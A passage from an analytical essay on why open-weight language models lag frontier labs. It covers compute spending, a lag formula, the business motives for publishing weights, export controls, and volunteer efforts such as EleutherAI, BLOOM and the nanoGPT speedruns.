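| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

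MiniMax's share is the least certain. About 40% of the estimated cost of its final runs comes from one video model, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share falls to about 12%. All these shares are based on spending. Processors sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual computation than of the spending. Even so, an estimate from company accounts and a count of processor-hours at a non-profit gave similar results. Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, combines them into a rule of thumb that about 80% of compute goes into research and development rather than the final model, with wide error bars.

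This is a problem for any group that can pay for only one run. Suppose a volunteer collective gets enough processor time to match Olmo 3's final runs. Ai2 used more than another four times that amount to find out which data mixture, learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) and scoring method worked. The collective would have to guess these or take them from someone else's report, and it couldn't afford a second run if a guess turned out badly. Small tests are cheaper, but some methods that help a small model stop helping a large one, which is why the frontier labs repeat their experiments at several sizes.

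But if most of the cost is in finding out what works, anyone who already knows can avoid most of it. Lambert thinks this is how the Chinese open-weight companies manage. They publish very thorough technical reports, so they don't have to repeat each other's experiments. Closed labs can read the reports too, but he expects them to gain less because they are usually some months ahead.

The accounts suggest the savings are limited. If followers could skip most experiments, MiniMax and Z.ai should spend a much larger share on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax's share is higher, though perhaps only because of the video model, and Z.ai's is almost the same as OpenAI's. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to be sure. Lambert says many companies turn open tools into private versions and stop improving the public ones. As of May 2026, he knew of no fully open recipe for large-scale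 reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, so anyone outside the companies would have to redo that work.

### Spending on each side

Epoch AI has compiled the 2025 spending of three companies, in millions of dollars. The periods differ because MiniMax and Z.ai published accounts for only part of the year.

| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first half |
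|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Compute for research and training was the largest expense at all three companies. Staff accounted for about 15% of MiniMax's expenses and 23% of Z.ai's. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. The gap is about twofold even after adjusting for the cost of living. Lower pay reduces Chinese developers' staff costs, but the gap also helps American labs hire the best people.

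The table's figures for Anthropic come from press reports and are probably too low. Kanchwala reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* that the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, against $6.8 billion in the table. It had an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, so its total costs must have been above $12 billion.

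Spending at the frontier labs has since risen quickly. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, 3.8 times the $2.334 billion of a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the three months to September, on revenue of $17 billion (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it for compute and infrastructure. OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which reached the press through the journalist Ed Zitron, show costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

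These totals include the cost of answering customers' questions, which doesn't directly improve a model, but their payments also fund the next model. Anthropic's revenue nearly covered its spending in the third quarter of 2026. MiniMax's revenue covered about a sixth of its expenses in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai's covered less than a tenth in the first half of that year.

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Scaling the table's part-year figures up to a full year gives a similar ratio. Counting only research and training, Anthropic spent about 11 times as much as Z.ai and 22 times as much as MiniMax.

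### The lag the spending gap implies

A simple model predicts the time lag that this gap produces. Suppose frontier labs multiply their compute by *g* every year, and better training methods make each unit of compute *a* times as effective each year. Their effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods, then grows by a factor of *ga* each year. *L* years ago, a lab that has effective compute *E* today had *E* ÷ (*ga*)^*L*.

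Now suppose an open developer uses equally good methods but has only 1/*R* of the compute. Its effective compute today is *E* ÷ *R*. It has reached the point where the frontier lab was *L* years ago if the two quantities are equal, which means (*ga*)^*L* = *R*, or

L = ln R / ln(g·a)

If *R* is 10, which is roughly Epoch AI's figure, and we set *g* to 5 and *a* to 3 for illustration, then *L* is 2.30 ÷ 2.71, or 0.85 years (about ten months). Each further halving of the open developer's compute adds about three months.

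The formula can also be used to estimate a compute gap from a lag. The lag Raschka measured on 3 December 2026 was 93 days, or 0.25 years, and 15 to the power of 0.25 is about 2. By this estimate, Moonshot was keeping up as if it had half the compute of a frontier lab, though the accounts of similar companies suggest it had a tenth or less.

Different growth rates don't resolve the puzzle. Anthropic's compute bill grew 3.8-fold in a year and OpenAI's planned spending about threefold. Compute itself may have grown faster than these dollar figures, because newer chips do more calculation per dollar. But if *g* were only 3, the predicted lag would be longer, almost 13 months, because the same compute gap equals more months of growth when the frontier grows more slowly.

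Lambert suggested that one reason open models stay close is that performance may rise only with the logarithm of compute. That could explain a small gap in scores but not a short lag, because the formula doesn't include scores. However little a tenfold increase in compute improves performance, the open developer still gets that improvement ten months later.

Some of the puzzle may come from the measurements. A lag of nine months corresponds to *R* = 7.6, and the eight months that CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro corresponds to *R* = 6. The puzzle is therefore much smaller for someone who trusts CAISI's partly private tests more than public benchmarks. Lags are also measured from a closed model's release, which may come months after its developer finished it. Epoch's accounts don't cover Moonshot, which may have had more compute than MiniMax or Z.ai.

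Training compute can be compared without company accounts. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and speculatively puts OpenAI's o1 at 4 × 10²⁵. The difference is again tenfold, yet R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, which would fit *R* = 2.6.

The formula's least realistic assumption is that both sides use equally good methods. If the open developer gets *e* times as much out of each unit of compute, *R* becomes *R*/*e*, and a fivefold advantage would cut ten months to three. That leaves open how a poorer company could be five times as efficient.

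A lab with less compute might make up for it with better ideas. DeepSeek developed ways to save memory and to run reinforcement learning more cheaply, and companies short of compute have a strong reason to look for such savings. They can also take more risks, since a failed experiment on a small run wastes less money. Epoch AI doubts that this is enough, because frontier labs have more compute for testing ideas and can pay researchers more, and some inventions help large runs more than small ones. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, produced most of the big advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI finds it more plausible that followers save several-fold by training on closed models' outputs, although it doubts that the saving reaches tenfold.

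In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert still expects the closed labs to pull ahead, partly because companies whose customers use AI agents at work can train on those customers' real problems.

### Why companies publish weights

MiniMax spent about $314 million in nine months and published many of the results. Lambert believes very few businesses have a real monetary reason to do this.

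Companies that pay for open models most often do so to build their reputation. One good open-weight model can win a company many users without a sales team or an advertising campaign, and it impresses investors. Lambert says many AI companies have raised a lot of money with less to show.

A company can also publish a model and sell the service of running it. Moonshot and Z.ai sell subscriptions for programming with their models, and demand is high even though anyone can download the weights. Most customers would rather pay a modest monthly fee than rent processors and install a model with more than a trillion weights.

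NVIDIA has a simpler reason to support open models, since every company that builds on one needs processors and NVIDIA sells them. Its engineers also learn from working on models what the next chips will have to do well. Lambert calls this the one great reason to be open and can't think of another company with a reason as obvious.

Cloud providers have a similar but weaker reason to pay for open models, since customers who run them often rent the computers. Amazon, the largest cloud provider, published its Ergo model in December 2026. The Rundown AI (2026), in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, reported that Amazon presented it as an American alternative to the Chinese models. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much.

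Finally, a company can publish a model to hurt rivals that charge for theirs. The investor Bill Gurley described this strategy in 2011, writing about Google. Google made its money from search, and it gave away the Android operating system and the Chrome browser so that no competitor could come between its search engine and the people using it. Meta's Llama fitted this pattern because Meta earns its money from advertising and would lose nothing if language models became free. But Gurley's argument assumed that software costs almost nothing to supply once it is written. A new generation of models can cost billions of dollars, and a company that wants to stay near the frontier needs one at least every year.

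### Why they stop

In a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models were better for privacy and safety, and that outside developers would improve Meta's own. Journalists later reported that Meta had discussed not releasing Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model, in favour of a closed one. In 2026 Meta released Llama's successor, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. According to Epoch AI, Meta was planning that April to offer open versions of its new models "eventually".

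Alibaba has moved the same way more gradually. Its Qwen models were the most capable small open models, and Lambert thought Google's, Microsoft's and Ai2's were major steps down. Several prominent people then left the Qwen team, and the company kept Qwen 3.6 Max closed. In November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max, which it says rivals OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It was not releasing that model's weights either, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

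In Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, Lambert argues that the better a model is, the more a company can earn by selling access to it, and the more it gives up by publishing it. He predicts that more companies will publish small models that customers can adapt to their own tasks, while fewer will publish models close to the frontier. He expects even NVIDIA to face pressure to pull back from open models, for example if its Nemotron models begin to compete with its biggest customers, or if those customers build their own chips and its profits shrink.

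By December 2026, the evidence was mixed. Meta and Alibaba support his prediction. Moonshot, which still publishes its strongest model, counts against it for now. So does Amazon, which published Ergo six months after the closed model it matched. Companies have also switched in the other direction, as Baidu did when it dropped its commitment to closed models after seeing the success of DeepSeek-R1.

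Lambert expected the Chinese companies to have trouble raising money before the American ones did, possibly as early as late 2026, and weaker models to follow three to nine months later. It is too early to check that forecast. If it comes true, the open-weight lag could grow within a year even if the technology doesn't change, because the companies that keep the lag short depend on continued funding from investors.

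### Chips for Chinese developers

The best open-weight models come from China, so American rules on chip sales affect the open-weight lag almost directly. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese factories can't yet make enough good ones. In April 2026, Epoch AI listed smuggling chips and renting them in data centres abroad as two ways around the restrictions. It guessed that the compute gap with the American labs had not changed much, and thought it unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. Export controls and the American boom in data-centre building could widen it. Epoch AI quoted Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

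Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has limited renting by requiring an American licence for advanced chips meant for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026). This is a worst-case prediction, and Moonshot has an interest in making the rule sound harmful. But a longer interval would substantially increase the lag, which grows until the next release. Going from six months to a year between releases would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were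 as close to the frontier on release day as the last. Other developers could release models in the meantime, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai would face the same rule.

Losing compute should also make each new model weaker relative to the frontier. By the formula, a company that lost half its compute would fall about three months further behind. Together, the two effects could roughly double a six-month lag.

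### Non-profits and public money

Ai2 and the Swiss project don't need investors and publish far more than the companies do, but their budgets are much smaller. Ai2 won $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA to build open models for science, and has begun installing the new processors. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $152 million in about 19 hours.

Ai2 answers that open work produces more research for the same money, since other researchers can reuse each training run and its data. That is a good argument for its scientific value, and no closed lab offers records like those behind *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. But other people's reuse doesn't give Ai2 more compute. Its largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has almost 90 times as many.

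The Swiss model, Apertus, comes from the universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. Its makers describe language models as infrastructure and want a public alternative to depending on a few providers. They trained the first version on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages and released it in September 2025, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They use only openly available data and leave out websites whose owners have opted out, including pages collected before the opt-out.

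Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) made the second version, *Apertus 1.5*, by continuing to train the existing models instead of starting again. The smaller model was trained on 4 trillion more tokens and the larger one on 2 trillion, in a mixture of text, images and audio. Both can now handle images and audio, and inputs four times as long. This choice by a public project with a limited budget fits Sernau's 2023 argument that retraining from scratch wastes earlier work.

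The team used roughly 2 million of the project's approximately 9 million allocated processor-hours for production runs. Experiments took at most about 78% of the allocation, since some of it may have gone unused. That upper limit is close to Ai2's share.

The 8-billion-weight version of Apertus 1.5 leads the fully open models of its class on tests of knowledge and instruction following, and on instruction following it also beats every open-weight model in the comparison. Yet Xu and colleagues say that fully open models still trail open-weight ones in capability and are becoming rarer because of the cost and complexity of development. No public project has tried to match Kimi K3, let alone Claude Fable 5.2. Lambert says the scale of investment has already begun to push non-profits out of building frontier-scale models.

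### The case for a consortium

Lambert proposes that many companies share the cost. He came to this idea after talking to Percy Liang of the Marin project, and he argues that a consortium is the only stable way to fund open models near the frontier over the long term.

He argues that as companies build more of their business on open models, they have more to lose if the supply stops. The cost of training one is rising from millions of dollars to billions, so few of these companies could replace it alone, but many might pay a tenth of the cost, or a fiftieth if enough others joined. In return, members could influence decisions such as model size and get early access to prepare their own software. He adds that demand would rise further if closed labs stopped selling their best models to everyone.

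Lambert then says his instinct is that the consortium would fail. Training a strong model requires one team to fit the hardware, data and software together and concentrate on its own goals, while a consortium would try to serve every member at once. He gives the same reason in *How open model ecosystems compound* for why the Chinese companies don't share one base model. Each adapts its model to its own processors and data, and all of these change quickly.

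His reply is that the need for open models, and the economic pressure to build them, will eventually make a consortium inevitable. This explains why companies would want to pay, but it doesn't address the objection that their money would buy a worse model. If members disagreed over what to build and the model ended up a year behind, even a fiftieth of the price might be too much.

The experiments make the problem harder. If 80% of the compute goes into finding out what works, the members must agree on a research programme as well as on one large training run. A bank may want experiments on long documents and a software company experiments on code, and these would compete for the same processor time.

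NVIDIA's Nemotron Coalition avoids some of these coordination problems. Lambert describes it as an attempt to start a consortium with one wealthy company paying. A single payer can settle disputes, so the project can begin without satisfying everyone. But the coalition depends on NVIDIA's willingness to continue, and Lambert wanted a consortium to end that kind of dependence on one company.

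## Dividing the work among volunteers

The hope that volunteers could build open-source AI together, as programmers had built Linux, is older than the idea of a consortium funded by companies. Linus Torvalds began the Linux operating system in 1991 and put its code on the internet, where thousands of strangers improved it until it ran most of the world's web servers. Whether volunteers can build a language model the same way depends on why the method worked for Linux and how much of the work of building a model is similar.

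### Why volunteers could build an operating system

Experienced managers had good reason to expect Linux to fail. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why adding people to a late software project makes it later. Workers and months are interchangeable only when the workers don't need to talk to each other, as when they reap wheat. Programmers need to talk because someone has to train each newcomer, and any two people whose work must fit together have to coordinate.

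In a group of *n* people, each person can pair up with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of links is

n(n − 1) / 2

Three people have three links between pairs, and four people have six. About 1,200 people registered for BigScience, the project behind BLOOM. If each of them had to coordinate with all the others, they would have 1,200 × 1,199 ÷ 2 = 719,400 links. If each link took one minute a week, every participant would spend about 20 hours a week keeping in touch, which is too much for a volunteer with a job.

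Dividing the same 1,200 people into 30 groups of 40, with one lead from each group talking to the other leads, reduces the number of links to about a thirtieth of the original. Each group has 780 links, which makes 23,400 for all the groups, and the leads have 435 among themselves, for a total of 23,835. At a minute per link, an ordinary member spends 39 minutes a week and a lead spends 68.

Eric Raymond, a programmer who ran his own email project by Torvalds's methods, thought open-source projects did even better than this. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay he was still revising in 2000, he objected that Brooks's formula assumes everybody talks to everybody. A typical open-source project has a core of one to three developers and a "halo" of people, often hundreds, who test the program and send in corrections. People in the halo work on separate problems and have little contact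 with each other. If 1,197 volunteers each dealt with one member of a core of three, the project would have only 1,200 links.

The halo is useful because of what Raymond called Linus's Law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He explains in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of the same essay, that people use a program in different ways and so run into different faults. With enough people looking, the cause of each fault will be obvious to somebody. People hunting for faults don't have to consult each other, so they need little coordination. Torvalds added a correction that matters for AI, which is that usually one person finds the problem and another understands it. He thought finding it was the harder part.

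Benkler (2002), in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, asked what other work people could do in this way. Benkler, a law professor, had examples from well outside software. Tens of thousands of people had mapped craters on Mars for NASA in sessions of about five minutes. He concluded that such projects do well under three conditions:

1. The work divides into modules that people can produce independently of each other.
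2. Most of the modules are small, so that someone with a little time and a little interest can still finish one.
3. Combining the modules is cheap, and so is weeding out the bad ones.

Novels mostly fail these tests, in his view, but Linux passes all of them. One person can write the code for one brand of printer in a few evenings, and a maintainer can read it, test it, and accept or reject it.

Benkler's argument also depends on the equipment being cheap and widely owned. Anyone with an ordinary computer could work on Linux, so the only scarce resource was people's talent. The equipment for training a frontier model is plainly neither cheap nor widely owned. But public institutions and cloud companies have sometimes lent volunteers the computers, which raises the question of whether volunteers could divide the rest of the work if the processors were free.

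### Which parts of a model volunteers can share

The best evidence comes from *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 projects that had published language models. The projects came from companies, research institutes, the National Library of Norway and grassroots groups, and ranged from Meta's Llama to Masakhane's work on African languages. In most of them, a small, selected group did the early work and outsiders joined after the release. The interviewers had looked for projects with a lot of collaboration, so the typical model probably has even less outside help. The interviews describe how people work, but can't show whether collaboration makes a model better.

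Collecting data meets Benkler's conditions well. A Norwegian speaker can check a few Norwegian sentences without consulting anyone who is working on Thai. Several of the developers said that volunteers were especially valuable for languages with little text online, because only native speakers can judge the quality. Combining the contributions takes work, though, because the project must set common standards and find out who owns the copyright. Companies that have paid to clean up a dataset also tend to keep it to themselves, and Linåker and colleagues found that organisations take more shared data than they contribute.

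Evaluation can also be divided among volunteers. One person can write a test, and a shared program can then run it on any model along with hundreds of other tests. EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness works this way and has become a standard tool.

Programs for training models are software, so Raymond's reasoning ought to apply to them directly. Outsiders do help, as when the National Library of Norway worked with Hugging Face to convert training code from one programming framework to another, and when Ai2's staff found and reported a bug in how PyTorch, a widely used framework, shuffled numbers. But few people know enough to contribute. An EleutherAI developer told the interviewers that outside contributions to its training program were rare and came mainly from people who used it in their jobs.

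Volunteers took up fine-tuning existing models faster than any other part of the work. One person can do it on a rented computer without asking anybody. Combining the results is harder. As Sernau noted, people can add LoRA corrections together, but the sum may not keep the skills of each one. In practice, most fine-tuned models are never merged, and thousands of variants accumulate on sites like Hugging Face.

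The pretraining run is the part of the work that volunteers can't divide, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the steps must run in order. Brooks compared such tasks to bearing a child, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. Many processors can share the arithmetic within a step, and paid networks of strangers try to do this over the internet, but that doesn't create work for more people. A few people monitor the run, restart it after a crash and decide whether to change a setting.

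Linåker and colleagues interviewed developers who said that at SpeakLeash, a Polish non-profit, the internal team did most of the training because few other people in Poland had the skill. Outside partners also had to join early in the planning, since late arrivals could disrupt the experiments and the allocation of processors.

The experiments before the training run can be only partly divided among volunteers. For Ai2's Olmo 3, they took more than four fifths of the compute. Ten people can test ten data mixtures at the same time if each has some processors. But the results can affect each other, since the best learning rate for one mixture may be wrong for another. Somebody has to decide which changes to adopt together and then pay for a larger test of the combination.

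Brooks's formula has limited relevance to pretraining, because a group of ten can run the training and ten people have only 45 communication links. The formula gives good reason to doubt that 1,200 volunteers would pretrain a model better than ten would, but it doesn't imply that ten volunteers would do worse than ten employees. If they do, the cause must be something else, such as the computers they can get or how long they stay.

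### Why users' fixes don't flow back

Linux also improves after its release because its users repair it. Lambert points out that open models lack this advantage. Users of open-source software share the cost of fixing faults and adding features, whereas the developer of an open model bears almost all of its cost.

Volunteers can share fixes to code more easily than fixes to model weights. If a Linux user finds that overly long names corrupt files, someone can trace the fault to a particular line and send a correction of a few words. The maintainer reads and accepts it, and everybody gets it in the next version. If a user finds that a model gets Portuguese tax law wrong, there is no particular line to correct. The user can train the model further on Portuguese tax documents, but that changes a great many weights and may make the model worse at something else. The developer can't tell by reading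 the changed weights whether they are safe to adopt. Even if the developer did adopt them, the next model would probably come from a new pretraining run, which wouldn't include the fix.

Faults in a language model are easier to find than to fix, whereas Torvalds thought the opposite was true of software. Millions of people can notice a wrong answer, but hardly any can correct the model in a way that others can use.

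Developers can still learn from their users by collecting examples of failures and training the next model on them, although they pay for that training themselves. AI Singapore, which adapts models to South-East Asian languages, has worked with the teams behind both Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Lambert also accepts that publishing a model lowers the cost of the developer's later work and helps other developers even more. He denies only that users' improvements accumulate in the model itself.

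Users also don't stay with one model long enough to build up a body of work on it. Linåker and colleagues cite earlier studies of Hugging Face, in which people gathered around each new model and then left for the next one. Most commenters wanted documentation or technical support, and few offered improvements. EleutherAI had promised the partly trained versions of its largest model to anyone who asked, but by early 2023 it had received no serious requests. Few people expect to use the same language model for even two years, whereas a programmer who repairs Linux expects to be using it in ten.

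### EleutherAI

EleutherAI was the first serious attempt by volunteers to keep up with a frontier lab. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started it in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 and publish the result. The founders had not expected to get very far, but it was the height of a pandemic and they had little else to do (EleutherAI, 2021). Leahy had free access to Google's TPUs, processors designed for AI, through a programme for researchers.

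OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so the volunteers made their own. The Pile, which they published on New Year's Day 2021, is about 800 gigabytes of text. It consists of 22 smaller collections, which made it a good task to divide. The following day they announced that CoreWeave, a cloud company, would give them the processors to train a model as large as GPT-3, free of charge. In return, the volunteers would thank CoreWeave prominently, make a smaller version that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights.

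While EleutherAI's volunteers waited for CoreWeave's machines, they used the TPUs to train two small models called GPT-Neo, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. They thought of the models as practice and left them in storage for months. When they published them in March 2021, the interest astonished them. In June they released GPT-J, which had 6 billion weights and performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3 and Curie, a model OpenAI sold. GPT-3 was then a year old, so EleutherAI was about 12 months behind OpenAI's mid-sized models. It had no equivalent to the largest GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights.

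The attempt to match that model was repeatedly delayed. By July 2021 the volunteers had a program that could train a model of 175 billion weights, but a worldwide shortage of processors held up CoreWeave's computers. When the machines arrived, the team spent two weeks getting the connections between them to work. They then began training a model with 20 billion weights, GPT-NeoX-20B, and realised too late that they had not left enough disk space for the copies of the model they wanted to save during training. They decided to move the copies by hand before the disk filled up, but according to the second history that EleutherAI published, in early 2023, they forgot more than once, and each time the run crashed.

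That mistake happened because EleutherAI relied on people with other jobs who looked in during their spare time, not because they lacked skill. A company would have had someone on duty to check the disk.

The volunteers released GPT-NeoX-20B on 9 February 2022, later than the end-of-year date they had planned. The delay was partly by choice. They had meant to stop after one pass through the Pile, about 300 billion tokens, but the model was still improving, so they continued to 400 billion. The model was then the largest language model anyone could download, but it was about a ninth the size of the largest GPT-3, which was 20 months old.

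The model's quality is harder to judge than its size. EleutherAI first reported that it did worse than an older public model with 13 billion weights, but a bug in the program that joined the pieces of the model had lowered its scores. The team also found that the scoring method could greatly change the results. A well-known multiple-choice exam can be scored by which letter the model prefers or by which full answer it prefers, and switching from letters to answers raised the score about as much as going from 6.7 billion to 175 billion weights. Claims from this period that one model was slightly ahead of another therefore deserve little trust.

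Then Leahy and Black left and founded Conjecture, an AI safety company. Gao and Ben Wang, who had announced GPT-J to the group, joined OpenAI. Stability AI, a start-up, hired most of the people who had worked on image generation. As people left, there was less to do on the server, which led more people to leave. Leahy had concluded that nobody can make volunteers do boring work without paying them. Stella Biderman, who stayed, also came to think the arrangement couldn't last, since EleutherAI was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for nothing.

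In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), all members of the group, compared its method to the development of Linux and quoted the line "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." They still listed unreliable participation first among the method's drawbacks. Volunteers lost interest, delivered their work late, or never delivered it. Phang and colleagues also worried that a laboratory with more processors could take an idea from the public chat and finish it first. They decided that the benefits of openness were worth the risk.

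In early 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit institute funded by grants and donations, with more than twenty of its regular contributors working full time. Until then, people had done research on top of a forty-hour job, which EleutherAI called "unsustainable for most contributors" when it announced the change. The institute now has 15 full- and part-time staff, by its own count, and about a dozen regular volunteers.

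EleutherAI had also stopped trying to build the largest open model. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was tied for sixth place in size among public models, and the largest was as big as GPT-3. The founders had wanted researchers to have models of that size to study, and now other people were supplying them. EleutherAI's next major release, Pythia, was a set of smaller models for studying how training works.

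EleutherAI's record fits the idea that a few volunteers can pretrain a model competently. Using donated machines, its volunteers got to less than a year behind OpenAI's mid-sized models. They couldn't go further because they couldn't get enough processors or keep their people, and Brooks's formula has little to do with either problem.

### BigScience and BLOOM

BigScience grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the two French organisations that built and ran Jean Zay, a public supercomputer with nearly 2,700 GPUs. They decided to train a language model roughly the size of GPT-3, and the project received a grant of time on the machine. Until then, according to *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan et al., 2022), EleutherAI had been the only non-corporate organisation outside China developing large language models.

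The organisers wanted many kinds of people involved, including lawyers, linguists and philosophers. They began with ten working groups and ended with 30, covering areas including data selection, model design, engineering, testing and law. The groups' chairs held a call every two weeks, and the project tried to make decisions by consensus. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) looks back on how this worked.

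Akiki and colleagues could trace contributions to the published results from 365 of the more than 1,200 people who registered. If those 365 had divided evenly into 30 groups with one lead each, they would have needed about 2,500 links. The true number must have been higher, because the organisers encouraged people to join more than one group. If all 1,200 had been active and each had joined two groups, the groups would have averaged 80 members and the project would have had about 95,000 links. Dividing people into groups saves much time only if most of them stay in one group.

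The groups also depended on one another. Ideally the project would have settled its rules for handling data, then found sources, then prepared the text, then analysed it. But the project had the supercomputer for only a limited time and needed the data ready for it, so the groups did much of this work simultaneously, with mixed success. In a survey at the end, participants rated communication within groups very highly and communication between groups much lower. Only 24 people answered, so the ratings are weak evidence, but they are what one would expect, because splitting a project into groups removes the links between groups, including some that the work needs.

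Paid staff dealt with many of these problems. Hugging Face supplied BigScience with one full-time and one part-time programme manager, and often assigned its own staff when volunteers had not reached a decision by a deadline. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have succeeded without them. Ding, Akiki and colleagues (2023) interviewed leaders of BigScience and two other open AI communities for *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access*, and describe BigScience's hired members as a "core engine" that kept the project moving during working hours.

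BigScience never became a legal entity. This let researchers at companies join without lengthy approval from their employers, but it also prevented the project from paying contributors or buying data licences.

The project released the resulting model, BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights, in July 2022. Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that just training a multilingual language model would have taken "significantly fewer participants", namely some of the modelling groups, the engineering group, and enough people to filter an existing collection of web text.

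The other participants achieved a good deal, but most of it wasn't meant to raise BLOOM's scores, and a team that only wanted to catch up with OpenAI would have skipped it. They assembled ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte collection of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. They chose the languages deliberately, while other developers mostly took whatever the web supplied, and they held events at which people listed sources in their own languages. They wrote an ethical charter and a licence that restricts harmful uses of the model, and 30 legal scholars spent a week on how different countries' laws would apply to it. The project produced at least 16 papers besides those on BLOOM and ROOTS, and led to successors such as BigCode, which works on models for programming. Nearly 70% of survey respondents said they would join a follow-up project.

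BLOOM, the largest volunteer project of its time, matched the largest GPT-3 in size about two years after OpenAI had announced it. Le Scao and colleagues report "competitive performance" on a wide variety of tests, and better results after further training on many tasks. But OpenAI was already selling InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it had trained with human feedback to follow instructions. The BLOOM project had not begun this newest stage of training. When Louis Castricato, a member of EleutherAI, started CarperAI to attempt it in the spring of 2022, he believed nobody else in open source was doing so, according to EleutherAI's second history. Present-day open-weight companies are three to nine months behind the frontier labs.

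BLOOM is a poor test of what volunteers can do alone, since a government supplied the computer and a company supplied the managers. It is better evidence of what extra people contribute. BigScience had several times more people than it needed to train the model, and the extra people made the data more varied and the project more carefully thought out, but they did not bring the model closer to the frontier.

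### Marin and the nanoGPT speed contests

More recent projects have tried to open up the experiments, which are easier to divide than the final run.

Marin, the project around Stanford's Percy Liang, calls itself an "open lab", and Linåker and colleagues describe it as borrowing its methods from open-source software. Anyone can propose an experiment on the public site that hosts its code, and other people review the proposal and the code before the experiment runs. Marin publishes the results even when an idea fails, so other groups don't have to repeat the failures. Its first model, released in May 2025 with 8 billion weights, scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 14 of 19 standard tests. This was a good result for a fully open model, but Llama 3.1 8B was ten months old by then and had been far from the frontier even when it was new. The wider community can suggest and check experiments,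 but a small team still looks after the large training runs, on processors that Google provides.

The nanoGPT speed contests divide the work much more completely. NanoGPT is Andrej Karpathy's short program for training small language models, and in 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan turned a version of it into a race. Contestants train a small model on eight NVIDIA H100 processors until its average penalty on unseen text falls to 3.28, and the fastest time wins. The penalty is the −log *p* of ordinary pretraining, so 3.28 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 4%. The starting program took 45 minutes in May 2024, and by January 2025 contestants had cut this to under three minutes.

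The contest meets all of Benkler's conditions. Each entry is a change to a short program that one person can make alone. The organisers can check it by running it, and once they accept it, the next contestant starts from the improved version. A three-minute run on eight processors uses 0.4 processor-hours, which costs about 80 cents at $2 per processor-hour. BLOOM's training run took more than a million processor-hours, so nobody could test an idea by repeating it.

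Some of the winning changes surely help only tiny models, but at least one has proved important for large ones too. In October 2024 Jordan set a new record with Muon, a different rule for updating the weights. The usual rule adjusts each weight according to its own history, while Muon updates a whole table of weights together and evens out the update so that a few strong directions of change don't dominate the rest. In 2025 Moonshot used a modified version to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights.

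The Muon optimizer is the best case for volunteers' methods, because it came out of a public contest with tiny models and Moonshot, a leading open-weight company, wanted to use it. Moonshot's engineers still had to find the changes that would make it work on a large model, and they needed the company's processors to do that.

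## Training one model on scattered computers

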